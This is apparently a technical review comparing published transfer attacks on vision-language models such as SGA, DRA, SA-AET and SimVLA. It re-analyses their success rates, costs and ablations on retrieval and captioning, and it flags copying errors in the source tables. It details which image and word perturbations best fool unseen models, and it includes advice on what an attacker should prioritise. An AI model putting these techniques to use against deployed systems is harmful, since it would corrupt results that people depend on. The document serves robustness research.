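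The results for transfer within a model family are less certain. Yu and colleagues report 97.68% for DeBias-Attack from ALBEF to TCL in their main comparison, but 91.89% for what appears to be the same setting in the table above. The lower figure would put DeBias-Attack behind SA-AET, which reaches 96.20%. From TCL to ALBEF, DeBias-Attack is behind SA-AET in the main comparison too, with 93.43% against 98.73%.

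The theoretical argument is also weaker than the measurements. To a first approximation, the correction raises the target's loss only if r points against the target's gradient. If r is irrelevant to the target, the theorem predicts no gain. Sign updates are a more likely explanation. They move every pixel by the same amount, so removing an irrelevant component lets more pixels follow the useful part of the gradient.

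### Better words or better gradients

An earlier attack, CMI-Attack, separates the effect of words from that of gradients. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision-Language Pre-training Models through Collaborative Multimodal Interaction*. It changes SGA in two ways. The attacker draws substitute words from GloVe, a table of word vectors in which words used in similar contexts lie close together, and also computes the image gradient during the text attack and carries it into the image attack as momentum.

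The ablation averages text and image retrieval, with ALBEF as the surrogate and a bound of 2/255:

| Version | TCL | CLIP-ViT | CLIP-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 51.38 | 41.96 | 44.87 |
| Shared gradients only | 54.10 | 42.54 | 45.49 |
| GloVe words only | 62.19 | 47.33 | 49.54 |
| Both | 65.91 | 48.00 | 50.46 |

The shared gradients add less than one point on either version of CLIP, while the new words add about five. Fu and colleagues present both changes as evidence that interaction between image and text is valuable, but most of the gain comes from a better word list. Their algorithm also has no second text stage, which may explain why the version with neither change averages 41.96% on CLIP-ViT, about three points above SGA in their main table. Ren and colleagues later gained a similar amount by deleting that stage.

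The choice of word list strongly affects the results. In text retrieval on CLIP-ViT, Fu and colleagues reached 41.10% with GloVe neighbours, 36.56% with BERT's suggestions and only 12.39% with synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary of word meanings. GloVe neighbours are words that appear in similar contexts, such as "man" and "woman", so they need not be synonyms. Much of the attack's success therefore seems to depend on making the caption false.

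### The reply from supporters of mixing

The WordNet result is also the best argument that image diversity is the bottleneck. With captions that keep their meaning, an image perturbation built from five scales gives an attack success rate of 12.39% on CLIP-ViT. Image perturbations at 2/255 evidently transfer badly, so there is plenty of room for a better image attack. Liu and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion to Ren and colleagues about the same baseline, arguing that SGA overfits because its inputs are not varied enough.

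SimVLA also uses more image diversity than its argument suggests. At each step, its optimiser averages gradients over four noisy copies of the image, which is a simple form of input diversity. All of its ablations use ALBEF as the surrogate, and in the SADCA experiments shuffling gained little over resizing on that surrogate. Shuffling gained far more from CLIP-ViT to ALBEF, where SimVLA reaches only 22.00%. In the re-runs by Ren and colleagues, SimVLA's lead over SA-AET on CLIP-ViT shrinks from almost fifteen points to one as the perturbation budget for the image grows from 2/255 to 16/255.

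The two approaches can also work together. Chen and colleagues added their caption changes, including the deleted stage, to path-sampling attacks that already used block shuffle and rotation. For transfer from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT, success rose from 46.75% to 52.64% for DRA and from 75.21% to 80.98% for SA-AET, although deleting the stage accounted for little of either gain. Their own attack without path sampling reached 74.85%, about six points below the SA-AET combination, so path sampling still helped after they had improved the captions.

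## Do mixing and path sampling beat resizing under equal conditions?

The DRA and SA-AET papers share their first two authors, Gao and Jia, so one team produced most of the evidence for path sampling. Ren and colleagues provided the best check on it by running SGA, DRA and SA-AET from the published code with default settings, as baselines for SimVLA. The table compares their success rates with those the methods' designers reported for text retrieval on Flickr30K, with ALBEF as the surrogate and CLIP-ViT as the target.

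| Bound | Measured by | SGA | DRA | SA-AET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | the designers of DRA | 33.38 | 39.14 | – |
| 2/255 | Ren and colleagues | 32.39 | 36.69 | 37.81 |
| 8/255 | the designers of DRA and SA-AET | 36.69 | 46.26 | 55.58 |
| 8/255 | Ren and colleagues | 42.94 | 44.79 | 55.21 |
| 16/255 | Ren and colleagues | 46.99 | 57.06 | 71.25 |

### DRA and SA-AET at 8/255

Gao and colleagues measured a lead of 9.6 points (78 images) for DRA over SGA at 8/255. In their re-run, Ren and colleagues measured a lead of 1.9 points (15 images). If the DRA and SGA scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.5 points, so the original lead is almost four standard errors and the re-run lead is less than one.

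A better test uses only the images on which one attack succeeds and the other fails. A 15-image lead is significant at the 5% level if there are at most 58 such images among the 815. Two different perturbations that each succeed on fewer than half of the images probably produce more than that.

SA-AET's success count fell much less, from 453 images in the table by Jia and colleagues to 450 in the re-run. It beat SGA by 100 images in the re-run, or about five standard errors. Its lead over SGA is just as large under the stricter R@10 test, where SA-AET reached 26.22%, DRA 16.97% and SGA 15.96%.

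Most of the disagreement about DRA comes from the SGA baseline. At least two other teams have measured SGA in this setting. Liu and colleagues, who proposed the LSSA shuffle, got 37.30%. Chen and colleagues got 39.14% for SGA and 47.12% for DRA. In total, four teams' SGA results range from 299 to 350 images, and three teams' DRA results range from 365 to 384. The averages differ by about seven points, which is probably a better estimate of DRA's advantage than either 9.6 or 1.9.

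*Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction* also lists 36.69%, 46.26% and 55.58% for the three attacks. These match the designers' figures exactly, as do nearly all of its R@1 figures for the three attacks with default settings. They are almost certainly copies, so they do not count as another measurement.

### A coincidence at 2/255

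The 2/255 figures need checking before anyone relies on them. Ren and colleagues list DRA at 36.69% on CLIP-ViT and 39.59% on CLIP-CNN for text retrieval, and 49.78% on CLIP-CNN for image retrieval. Gao and colleagues list the same three figures for SGA at 8/255.

A single match could easily be chance, because rates on 815 images can take only a limited number of values. For example, Chen and colleagues report 39.14% for SGA at 8/255, and Gao and colleagues report the same figure for DRA at 2/255. Three matches in one row are much less likely to be chance, so a copying error is likely. Any such error did not affect the whole row, because the figures for TCL and for R@10 do not match. Another sign of hand copying is that Ren and colleagues give DRA's image-retrieval rate on CLIP-ViT as 47.97% in two tables and 47.79% in a third.

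Ren and colleagues also ran the three attacks at 2/255 with several changes, and those rows don't show the coincidence:

| Version at 2/255, ALBEF → CLIP-ViT | SGA | DRA | SA-AET | DRA's lead over SGA (images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 32.39 | 36.69 | 37.81 | 35 |
| Without the second text attack | 35.71 | 36.56 | 38.18 | 7 |
| With SimVLA's optimiser | 34.11 | 35.45 | 38.16 | 11 |
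| After JPEG compression of the image | 32.64 | 34.60 | 37.06 | 16 |
| After reducing the colour depth | 33.01 | 34.97 | 35.71 | 16 |

DRA leads by one to two points in the last four rows. Each lead is smaller than its standard error, and the rows share the same photographs, so their agreement adds little evidence. The row without the second text attack is the fairest comparison, because SGA and DRA choose captions the same way there and differ only in how they change the image. DRA leads by seven images in that row.

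SA-AET leads SGA by 20 to 44 images across the five rows. On TCL, without the second text attack, SA-AET leads by 60 images out of 949, while DRA leads by four.

In the 2/255 tables by Gao and colleagues, DRA has a larger lead over SGA, 39.14% to 33.38%. But their SGA row exactly repeats the averages that Lu and colleagues published in 2023. The comparison is therefore between runs by different teams, and the baseline differences above show how much results can vary between teams.

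MSCOCO's larger test set makes the comparison more precise. At 2/255, Ren and colleagues report rates of 58.11% for SGA, 59.79% for DRA and 61.50% for SA-AET. The standard error of each difference is about 1.3 points, so DRA's 1.7-point lead over SGA could be chance, while SA-AET's 3.4-point lead probably is not.

### The margin depends on the bound and on the pair of models

The next table shows the average gain over SGA, in percentage points, for text retrieval on Flickr30K, with the twelve surrogate-target pairs grouped by model type. "Own" results come from the designers' tables, and "re-run" results come from those of Ren and colleagues.

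| Direction of transfer | DRA, 2/255 (own) | DRA, 2/255 (re-run) | DRA, 8/255 (own) | SA-AET, 2/255 (re-run) | SA-AET, 8/255 (own) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF or TCL → either CLIP | 5.9 | 4.3 | 10.1 | 6.7 | 18.4 |
| Either CLIP → ALBEF or TCL | −0.6 | 0.5 | 3.9 | 1.0 | 11.5 |
| Between ALBEF and TCL | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 7.7 | 7.5 |
| Between the two CLIPs | 5.3 | 3.7 | 10.5 | 6.7 | 16.4 |

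At 2/255, path sampling gains almost nothing when the surrogate is a CLIP model and the target is a fused model. In the designers' own table, DRA did worse than SGA on three of the four such pairs. At 8/255, path sampling gains clearly on those pairs, especially with SA-AET. The top-left pair of 2/255 columns includes the suspect figures, but leaving them out changes little, because in the re-run DRA's gain from TCL to the two CLIP models is also 4.3 points.

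The gains between ALBEF and TCL do not grow with the bound. SGA already breaks about 90% of the matches there at 8/255, which leaves little room for improvement.

Ren and colleagues also tested the attacks on BLIP, a VLP model with a ViT-B image encoder. Images made on ALBEF succeeded 36.07% of the time with SGA, 37.18% with DRA and 43.31% with SA-AET. For images made on CLIP-CNN, the rates were 13.62% with SGA, 15.21% with DRA and 14.23% with SA-AET. Again, SA-AET clearly improved on SGA with a fused surrogate, but neither DRA nor SA-AET improved on it much with a CLIP surrogate.

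In the re-run from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT, SA-AET's lead over SGA grows steadily with the perturbation bound, from 5.4 points at 2/255 to 12.3 at 8/255 and 24.3 at 16/255. DRA's lead over SGA falls from 4.3 to 1.9 and then rises to 10.1, which is an unlikely pattern. If SGA's rate at 8/255 were closer to the values other teams found, DRA's lead would also grow steadily.

The bound may matter because it limits the size of the triangle. At 2/255, its corners differ by at most two colour steps at any pixel, far less than the noise that all three attacks add to each copy, so a blend's position in the triangle probably makes little difference to the gradient. At 16/255, the corners can be 16 steps apart.

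### The cost of path sampling

SGA makes five forward and five backward passes through the surrogate's image encoder at each of its ten steps, or 100 passes per image. DRA's first step is the same. At each of the other nine steps, DRA makes five forward and five backward passes for the trial steps, five more forward passes to score them, and five forward and five backward passes for the resized copies. This adds up to 140 forward and 95 backward passes per image, or 235 in total. SA-AET needs the same number as DRA, because it changes only where the blends come from and how it computes the loss.

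The measured times fit this count. Gao and colleagues report that making the image takes 2.3 to 2.6 times as long with DRA as with SGA, depending on the surrogate. The text attack takes about the same time for both, so including it lowers the ratio to between 1.6 and 2.3.

Two other teams timed complete attacks on the Flickr30K test set with ALBEF as the surrogate. The table combines their measurements. Its last column, taken from the SADCA supplement, gives the average text-retrieval success rate on TCL and the two CLIP models at 8/255. Attacks marked "50 steps" ran for 50 steps instead of ten, and SIA is the block-wise image transformation.

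| Attack | Time, Ren and colleagues (s) | Time, SADCA supplement (h) | Average success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | 3,213 | 0.83 | 54.72 |
| DRA | 6,238 | 1.57 | 62.46 |
| SA-AET | 8,040 | 2.12 | 69.74 |
| SGA + SIA, 50 steps | – | 3.95 | 67.99 |
| SADCA | – | 4.40 | 88.35 |
| SA-AET + SIA, 50 steps | – | 11.08 | 83.85 |

Both teams found that DRA takes about 1.9 times as long as SGA, and that SA-AET takes about 2.5 times as long. Ren and colleagues ran SA-AET on an L40S, a newer graphics card than the RTX 3090 they used for the other attacks, so their time for it may be too low. In their tests, SA-AET also used more memory than SGA (9.5 GiB compared with 7.0 GiB).

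SADCA needs more computation than ten-step SGA, but it took less than half as long as 50-step SA-AET with SIA and transferred better on average. SimVLA, which has no path sampling, took 2,873 seconds and used 4.4 GiB, both less than SGA. It had a higher success rate than SA-AET when transferring from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT at all three bounds. An attacker with limited computing time would therefore do better to improve the choice of words before adding path sampling.

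### The missing control

A fair comparison would give SGA the same budget as DRA, or about twelve copies per step instead of five. None of these papers includes that test, and none compares path sampling with random resizing and padding. Equal budgets matter because Zhao and colleagues found that some newer attacks on classifiers lost their advantage over random resizing when every method used the same number of copies.

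Two results suggest that extra computation would not close the gap. On TCL, SGA did no better with seven scales than with five. The SADCA supplement reports that SGA got worse on all twelve pairs of surrogate and target when run for 50 steps, which takes 250 forward and 250 backward passes, more than twice DRA's total.

The supplement's figure of 4.36% in that row, for 50-step SGA from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT, is probably 34.36% with the first digit missing. The printed rate is far below every comparable result, and no whole number of images out of 815 gives it, whereas 280 images give 34.36%.

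With 50 steps, SA-AET improved on eleven pairs and stayed the same on the twelfth. Here are the 50-step results for six of the pairs, with and without SIA:

| Surrogate → target (text retrieval, 8/255, 50 steps) | SGA | SGA + SIA | SA-AET | SA-AET + SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF → CLIP-ViT | 34.36 (corrected) | 49.82 | 60.61 | 75.71 |
| TCL → CLIP-ViT | 31.17 | 52.87 | 56.20 | 77.04 |
| CLIP-ViT → ALBEF | 21.17 | 54.33 | 45.57 | 79.04 |
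| CLIP-ViT → CLIP-CNN | 49.43 | 89.02 | 78.67 | 94.76 |
| CLIP-CNN → ALBEF | 15.51 | 20.96 | 31.07 | 38.69 |
| CLIP-CNN → CLIP-ViT | 38.16 | 47.24 | 61.72 | 69.57 |

These results are the best support for Gao and colleagues' claim that SGA overfits its surrogate. Extra steps give an attack more chances to fit the surrogate, and they hurt SGA but helped SA-AET. In transfer from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT, ten-step SA-AET with 235 passes succeeded on 173 more images than 50-step SGA with 500. Some of that lead comes from SA-AET's choice of captions. The test also uses the extra passes for more steps, so SGA might still gain from more copies at each step.

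SIA seems to add little computation. On ALBEF, about 18% of SGA's running time goes to the text attack, according to Gao and colleagues, and the rest grows with the number of steps. SGA with 50 steps should therefore take about 3.6 hours on the hardware used in the SADCA paper, which measured 3.95 hours with SIA. If so, SGA with and without SIA can be compared at nearly equal running time. Adding SIA gains 33 points when attacks transfer from CLIP-ViT to ALBEF and 15 from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT, but only five from CLIP-CNN to ALBEF.

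SIA beats path sampling when the surrogate is CLIP-ViT, and path sampling beats SIA with the other three surrogates in the table. The gain from using both is almost exactly the sum of their separate gains. From ALBEF to CLIP-ViT, SIA alone adds 15.5 points, path sampling alone adds 26.3, and the two together add 41.4. From CLIP-ViT to ALBEF, the figures are 33.2, 24.4 and 57.9. The two methods seem to correct different weaknesses of the surrogate's gradient, because if both only averaged away the same noise, the second should add less once the first is in place.

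### Adversarially trained targets

The ranking of the attacks reverses on targets trained to resist adversarial images. Ren and colleagues tested images made on ALBEF against two such versions of CLIP, TeCoA and FARE. TeCoA trains the model to match adversarial images to the right text, and FARE trains it to keep their embeddings close to those of the clean images.

| Target | Task | SGA | DRA | SA-AET |
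|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | text retrieval | 58.00 | 53.70 | 53.10 |
| TeCoA | image retrieval | 70.60 | 66.46 | 66.52 |
| FARE | text retrieval | 41.60 | 38.20 | 38.60 |
| FARE | image retrieval | 61.76 | 58.34 | 59.02 |

SGA outperforms both path-sampling attacks in every row. In text retrieval, it leads by 30 to 49 images out of 1,000, or 1.4 to 2.2 standard errors. No single lead is conclusive, but SGA also leads in image retrieval.

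These rates are not comparable with the others in this section. They come in steps of 0.1, which suggests that the scoring used all 1,000 test images, including those the model got wrong before any attack. Including those images would raise all the rates but should affect the three attacks about equally, so it does not explain the reversal.

Ren and colleagues do not discuss why the order changes. A small perturbation probably has little effect on a hardened target, so the attack would depend mostly on the altered captions. That should favour DRA and SA-AET, because they choose captions mainly by how badly they fit the clean photograph. The result is therefore puzzling, and it comes from one team using one surrogate. Still, a lead on ordinary models does not guarantee a lead on hardened ones.

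### Ranking the claims by strength of evidence

For targets without adversarial training, the claims rank as follows, from best to worst supported:

1. **Rearranging the image beats resizing when CLIP-ViT is the surrogate.** Two teams found large gains when they added block-wise changes to SGA, and the SADCA experiments found the same against random resizing itself.
2. **SA-AET beats SGA at 8/255 and above.** Two teams agree on SA-AET's success rate to within three images, and SGA did not catch up when it had more computation. The claim ranks second because nobody has tested SA-AET against random resizing.
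3. **DRA beats SGA at 8/255.** Three teams found a lead, but its size depends on whose SGA result is the baseline.
4. **SA-AET beats SGA at 2/255.** It led on all twelve pairs in the re-run, but the lead was negligible from CLIP to fused models, and only one team has measured it.
5. **Rearranging beats random resizing when ALBEF or TCL is the surrogate.** The SADCA experiments found a small gain for one transformation and a loss for another.
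6. **DRA beats SGA at 2/255.** The lead shrinks to seven images when both attacks choose their captions in the same way.
7. **Blending in other photographs beats resizing.** For attacks that make a separate perturbation for each image, the one direct test, inside MAA, went against it.

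## How much of the gain comes from the image and how much from the text?

Nearly every attack in these comparisons changes a word in each caption as well as the pixels, so some of the gain credited to path sampling or image mixing may come from the text changes. For example, DRA's lead over SGA at 2/255 shrinks to seven images once both attacks choose their captions the same way.

### Image-only and text-only attacks

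Gao and colleagues ran several simpler attacks alongside SGA and DRA. The table gives their text-retrieval rates on Flickr30K at 8/255, with ALBEF as the surrogate. The image counts in brackets are inferred from the rates.

| Attack | What it changes | CLIP-ViT | TCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | image only | 10.67 (87) | 24.03 (228) |
| BERT-Attack | one word per caption | 29.33 (239) | 12.64 (120) |
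| Sep-Attack | both, independently | 34.11 (278) | 39.30 (373) |
| Co-Attack | both, together | 29.82 (243) | 39.52 (375) |
| SGA | both | 36.69 (299) | 87.88 (834) |
| DRA | both | 46.26 (377) | 91.57 (869) |

On CLIP-ViT, changing one word per caption breaks 239 matches with the photographs left unchanged. SGA, which also changes the photographs, breaks only 60 more. The gap is smaller in image retrieval, where changing the words alone reaches 43.17% and SGA reaches 46.78%. On TCL, changing the words alone breaks 120 matches and SGA breaks 834, so most of SGA's success there depends on changing the photographs.

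The pixel bound matters far more on TCL for the same reason. Raising it from 2/255 to 8/255 increases PGD's broken matches from 29 to 228 on TCL, but only from 73 to 87 on CLIP-ViT. Ren and colleagues varied both the pixel bound and the number of changed words for SimVLA. Halving the bound from 2/255 to 1/255 broke matches for 165 fewer images on TCL and 40 fewer on CLIP-ViT. Allowing a second changed word broke matches for 137 more images on CLIP-ViT, while raising the bound to 8/255 added only 88.

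The altered captions work about equally well whichever surrogate they are made on. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, captions made on CLIP-ViT itself broke 231 of its matches, while those made on ALBEF, TCL and CLIP-CNN broke 239, 242 and 221. In the MAA paper, Zhang and colleagues suggest that text attacks overfit less because most VLP models share the same text encoder. But CLIP's developers trained their own text encoder, so it seems likelier that the captions transfer because losing an important word makes them describe the picture less well, whichever model reads them.

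Ren and colleagues also tested a defender who knows which word the attacker changed, and the results support this. Replacing that word with a random string lowered SGA's rate on CLIP-ViT only from 32.39% to 30.31%, and deleting it lowered the rate to 27.85%. Neither defence restores the original word, and most of the attack's success remains.

In these results, changing the words breaks fewer matches than PGD on the surrogate, ALBEF (11.57% against 93.74%), but more on CLIP-ViT. The CLIP-ViT result contradicts a common view of text attacks. *A Unified Understanding of Adversarial Vulnerability Regarding Unimodal Models and Vision-Language Pre-training* (2024), for example, describes text-only attacks as less effective because words are discrete and an attacker cannot follow a gradient through them.

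### Why the rates do not add

On CLIP-ViT, the image-only and text-only rates add up to 40%, or 326 images. Sep-Attack, which changes both the image and the text, breaks 278. On TCL, the two rates add up to 348 images, and Sep-Attack breaks 373.

Both results follow from how R@1 works. An attack succeeds when a wrong caption outscores all five correct ones, so it must erase the best correct caption's lead over the best wrong one. Suppose that lead is 0.04 in cosine similarity, and that the pixel changes and the word change each reduce it by 0.03. Neither is enough alone, but together they are. If the lead is only 0.02, either change is enough, and adding the success rates of the image-only and text-only attacks counts the same image twice.

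Adding the image-only and text-only totals counts an image twice if either change breaks it on its own. On CLIP-ViT, these images outnumber the ones that need both changes. On TCL, at least 25 images must need both changes, because Sep-Attack breaks 25 more than the two totals combined.

The image and text changes can also work against each other. From CLIP-ViT to ALBEF, the altered captions alone break 92 matches, but Sep-Attack breaks only 73. Sep-Attack does not prevent the image and the caption from moving in the same direction, which would leave them fairly well matched. The text-only figures are the same as those of Lu and colleagues, so some of this gap may come from differences between runs.

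For the same reasons, subtraction doesn't isolate the image's contribution. DRA's 46.26% minus the text-only 29.33% leaves about 17 points, but these also include DRA's different choice of words and the matches that break only when both the image and the text change.

### The ablations of DRA and SA-AET

Gao and colleagues removed DRA's two changes to SGA one at a time. These are the image sampling and a new text objective, which scores captions mainly against the clean photograph. Removing the image sampling weakened the attack more than removing the text objective on TCL, but less on the two CLIP models.

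Their sweep of the text weights shows how much the text contributes, because the finished images are the same in every run. Raising the weight on the clean photograph from 0.2 to 0.6 added about four points on CLIP-ViT. At either setting, changing how the remaining weight was divided between the last two adversarial images changed the result by no more than four images, so those two are nearly interchangeable in the caption search.

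Jia and colleagues ran the same sweep for SA-AET. The next table gives the number of broken matches for both attacks at clean weights of 0.2 and 0.6. At 0.2, it uses the setting closest to SGA, which puts the remaining 0.8 on the final adversarial image.

| Target | SGA | DRA, 0.2 | DRA, 0.6 | SA-AET, 0.2 | SA-AET, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCL (949 images) | 834 | 857 | 869 | 915 | 915 |
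| CLIP-ViT (815) | 299 | 340 | 377 | 420 | 454 |
| CLIP-CNN (783) | 310 | 361 | 388 | 409 | 448 |

On CLIP-ViT, DRA beats SGA by 78 images, or 9.6 points. Changing the text weights accounts for 37 of those images. The other 41 come from the image sampling and from raising the clean photograph's weight at this stage from 0, as in SGA, to 0.2. Unless that increase hurt the attack, the image sampling accounts for at most 41 images, or five points.

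SA-AET depends much less on the text. Even with the lower clean weight, it breaks 121 more of CLIP-ViT's matches and 81 more of TCL's than SGA does. With the better text weights, it breaks another 34 on CLIP-ViT and no more on TCL.

Jia and colleagues also removed SA-AET's three parts one at a time: path sampling for the image, the text objective and the text-derived projection. They used ALBEF and CLIP-ViT as surrogates and tested the attacks from each on the other three models. Every removal weakened the attack on all six surrogate-target pairs, so each part contributes, but the sweep is a better measure of the text's contribution.

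### Removing the third stage from DRA and SA-AET

Ren and colleagues argue that SGA's second text attack overfits the surrogate, and also removed it from DRA and SA-AET. The table gives text-retrieval rates at 2/255 with ALBEF as the surrogate.

| Attack | CLIP-ViT, with | CLIP-ViT, without | TCL, with | TCL, without | CLIP-CNN, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | 32.39 | 35.71 | 45.84 | 46.68 | 42.82 |
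| DRA | 36.69 | 36.56 | 48.16 | 47.10 | 42.70 |
| SA-AET | 37.81 | 38.18 | 54.69 | 53.00 | 44.17 |

Without the third stage, DRA is almost level with SGA on all three targets and trails it by one image on CLIP-CNN. SA-AET keeps a large lead only on TCL.

The table leaves out the CLIP-CNN rates with the third stage because they seem to have been scored differently from the rates without it. SGA's rate of 35.12% with the stage fits a base of 783 images, the usual number for CLIP-CNN. Its rate of 42.82% without the stage fits 815, the number for CLIP-ViT, and does not fit 783. The three rates without the stage share the base of 815, so they are comparable with one another, but SGA's apparent gain of almost eight points from dropping the stage is not reliable.

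This also weakens Ren and colleagues' conclusion that deleting the stage helps all three attacks on average. In text retrieval on CLIP-ViT and TCL, deletion clearly helps only SGA, which gains 27 images on CLIP-ViT. DRA loses 1 image on CLIP-ViT and 10 on TCL, while SA-AET gains 3 on CLIP-ViT and loses 16 on TCL.

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern on CLIP-ViT at 8/255, using versions of the attacks that also included block shuffle and rotation and the researchers' own word selection. Removing the third stage raised SGA's success rate by almost ten points, but it only lowered DRA's from 53.50% to 52.64% and raised SA-AET's from 80.25% to 80.98%, a difference of about seven images in each case.

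Deleting the third stage changes little for DRA and SA-AET, probably because they already choose their final captions mostly against the clean photograph, as the first stage does. SGA chooses its final captions against the adversarial image alone. Much of DRA's lead on CLIP therefore seems to come from avoiding a weakness in SGA's captions, which an attacker can also avoid by skipping the third stage.

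### Image-only tests

In the MAA paper, Zhang and colleagues compared attacks with and without their caption changes, using CLIP-ViT as the surrogate and a bound of 4/255. The text-only column comes from a separate table in the same paper.

| Target | PGD, image only | SGA, image only | Words only | SGA, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 7.48 | 15.58 | 24.79 | 32.14 |
| CLIP-CNN | 8.94 | 15.33 | 30.27 | 44.01 |
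| ALBEF | 2.82 | 5.11 | 9.18 | 14.86 |
| TCL | 5.16 | 7.06 | 9.59 | 16.26 |

SGA's images transfer better than PGD's on all four targets, and about twice as well on ViT-L/14. This gain comes from SGA's image attack, which uses a set of captions as well as resizing. SGA's images alone still break fewer matches than altered words alone on every target. Zhang and colleagues conclude that researchers should focus on improving the image attack, partly because readers notice altered words more easily than altered pixels.

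The MAA ablation, which swaps one image transformation for another, is close to a controlled test of the image's contribution. MAA chooses the altered caption using only the clean caption and the clean photograph, so the captions should not depend on the image transformation. The 29-point gain from enlarged sliding windows on ViT-L/14 therefore comes from the image. Mixing in other photographs gives no gain.

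ETU, the attack that introduced ScMix, leaves captions unchanged, so its results come from the image alone. Zhang and colleagues reported that ScMix improved transfer when they used it to train local regions of the perturbation, but weakened transfer when they used it on the whole perturbation. The MAA paper tested ETU's perturbations, which reached 8.22% on ViT-L/14 and 7.79% on CLIP-CNN, about the same as PGD. On TCL they reached 12.43%, more than twice PGD's rate. But ETU must use one perturbation for every photograph, while PGD makes a new one each time, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of mixing.

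### A test that would isolate image mixing

To measure what a change to the image attack is worth, researchers need to give every method the same fixed captions:

1. Alter each caption once, using only the clean caption and the clean photograph, and save the result.
2. Run every image attack against those saved captions, with the same surrogate, bound and number of gradient computations.
3. Test the finished images with the saved captions and again with the clean captions.
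4. Test the saved captions with the clean photographs, to measure what the words achieve alone.
5. Record which images each attack breaks, so that a paired test can compare two methods.

Testing with both clean and altered captions matters because R@1 counts only whether the top result is correct. With clean captions, a useful improvement to the image may still be too small to change that result. Altered captions already reduce the correct answer's lead, so the same improvement can break many more matches. A method that wins under both conditions has a better image attack. If it wins only with captions it chose itself, the advantage may come from the text.

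The rows without the third stage come closest to this test for path sampling, and they show almost no gain for DRA at 2/255. The papers that introduced DRA and SA-AET report no such test at 8/255, the bound they use for their main results.

The gain from block shuffle and rotation is probably too large to come from the text. When Chen and colleagues added this transformation to SGA, the attack from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT succeeded on 200 more images at a perturbation limit of 8/255. The largest caption effect that Ren and colleagues measured by ablation on that pair was 89 more images at 2/255, from SimVLA's better choice of words.

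## Do the gains carry over to captioning, grounding and entailment?

Developers also train VLP models further for tasks other than retrieval. In captioning, the model writes a description of a picture. In visual grounding, it finds the region that a phrase describes, such as "woman in blue coat". In visual entailment, it decides whether a picture supports a sentence, contradicts it or does neither. An adversarial image made for retrieval may disturb these tasks too, because the models rely on similarly trained image encoders. In 2023, Lu and colleagues presented SGA as an attack that transfers to several tasks.

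Gao and colleagues tested this for SGA and DRA, and Jia and colleagues added SA-AET. Both teams ran the ordinary retrieval attack on ALBEF and passed the resulting images, unchanged, to models for other tasks. For captioning, they attacked MSCOCO photographs and generated captions with BLIP. For grounding, they attacked photographs from RefCOCO+, which pairs images with phrases that each pick out one object, and used a version of ALBEF trained for grounding.

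### Captioning

A captioning model receives only the image, so altered captions cannot add to the attack's success as they do in retrieval. Those captions still guide the pixel changes during the attack, but SGA and DRA prepare them the same way, and DRA's new text objective applies only after the image is finished. Captioning therefore isolates the effect of DRA's image sampling better than most of the retrieval tests do.

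| Attack (ALBEF → BLIP, MSCOCO) | BLEU-4 | METEOR | ROUGE-L | CIDEr | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 31.0 | 60.0 | 133.3 | 23.8 |
| SGA | 28.0 | 24.6 | 51.2 | 91.4 | 17.7 |
| DRA | 27.2 | 24.2 | 50.7 | 88.3 | 17.2 |
| SA-AET | 21.0 | 20.5 | 45.2 | 65.7 | 13.6 |

Like CIDEr, the other four measures compare the model's caption with human ones, and lower scores mean a stronger attack. BLEU-4 counts matching runs of up to four words. METEOR also counts matching word stems and synonyms, and ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that both captions contain in the same order. SPICE compares the objects, attributes and relations that the captions mention.

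SGA lowers CIDEr by 41.9 points and DRA lowers it by 45.0, so sampling from the whole triangle adds only 3.1 points to what SGA achieves with resizing. On the other four measures, DRA is less than one point ahead. DRA's lead was also small in two earlier results that do not depend on a caption losing first place, R@10 and the loss caused on the target model.

SA-AET lowers CIDEr by 67.6 points, half of the clean score. This drop cannot be attributed to sampling alone, because SA-AET also compares image and text in a text-derived subspace. On TCL, the target most like ALBEF, adding that projection to DRA raised attack success on retrieval by 3.3 points, compared with 4.9 points for the full change from DRA to SA-AET. BLIP's image encoder is a ViT-B/16, like those of ALBEF and TCL, so the projection may also explain much of the captioning gain. Jia and colleagues removed SA-AET's parts one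 at a time only in retrieval, so how much each part contributes to the captioning gain is unknown.

The evidence also comes from one team. Jia and colleagues report the same SGA and DRA rows as Gao and colleagues, so theirs are not a second measurement, and Ren and colleagues did not include captioning in their re-runs. *DDGA*, whose attack learns its mixing weights, reports a further lead over earlier attacks in captioning, but its abstract does not say how large.

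### What a falling CIDEr score means

For a caption c and m human captions r₁, …, rₘ of the same picture, the basic CIDEr score is

CIDEr(c) = (10/4) · Σₙ (1/m) Σⱼ cos( gₙ(c), gₙ(rⱼ) ), for n = 1, 2, 3, 4

Here gₙ(c) lists a weight for every run of n words in the caption. The weight is higher for runs that appear in few other pictures' captions, so "riding a unicycle" counts for more than "in the". Common software also penalises captions whose length differs from that of the human-written ones. Papers usually multiply the score by 100, so 133.3 is not a percentage.

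A correct caption can score badly on this formula. Suppose the human caption for a photograph is "a man riding a horse on the beach". The caption "a person on horseback beside the ocean" is true, but it shares no pair of consecutive words with the human caption. The caption "a man riding a cow on the beach" is false, but five of its seven pairs of consecutive words match. Using several human captions reduces this problem but does not remove it.

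A lower average also does not show how many pictures the attack affected. SGA's 31% drop could mean that BLIP describes about a third of the photographs uselessly and the rest as before, or that most captions became a little vaguer. Counting the captions that became false would distinguish these cases, but neither paper does so.

SPICE depends less on exact phrasing than CIDEr does, but it falls only slightly less. It drops by 26% under SGA, 28% under DRA and 43% under SA-AET, compared with 31%, 34% and 51% for CIDEr. If the attacks had merely made BLIP reword true descriptions, SPICE should have fallen much less. The attacks probably changed the content of many captions, although a true caption that mentions different objects would also lose SPICE points.

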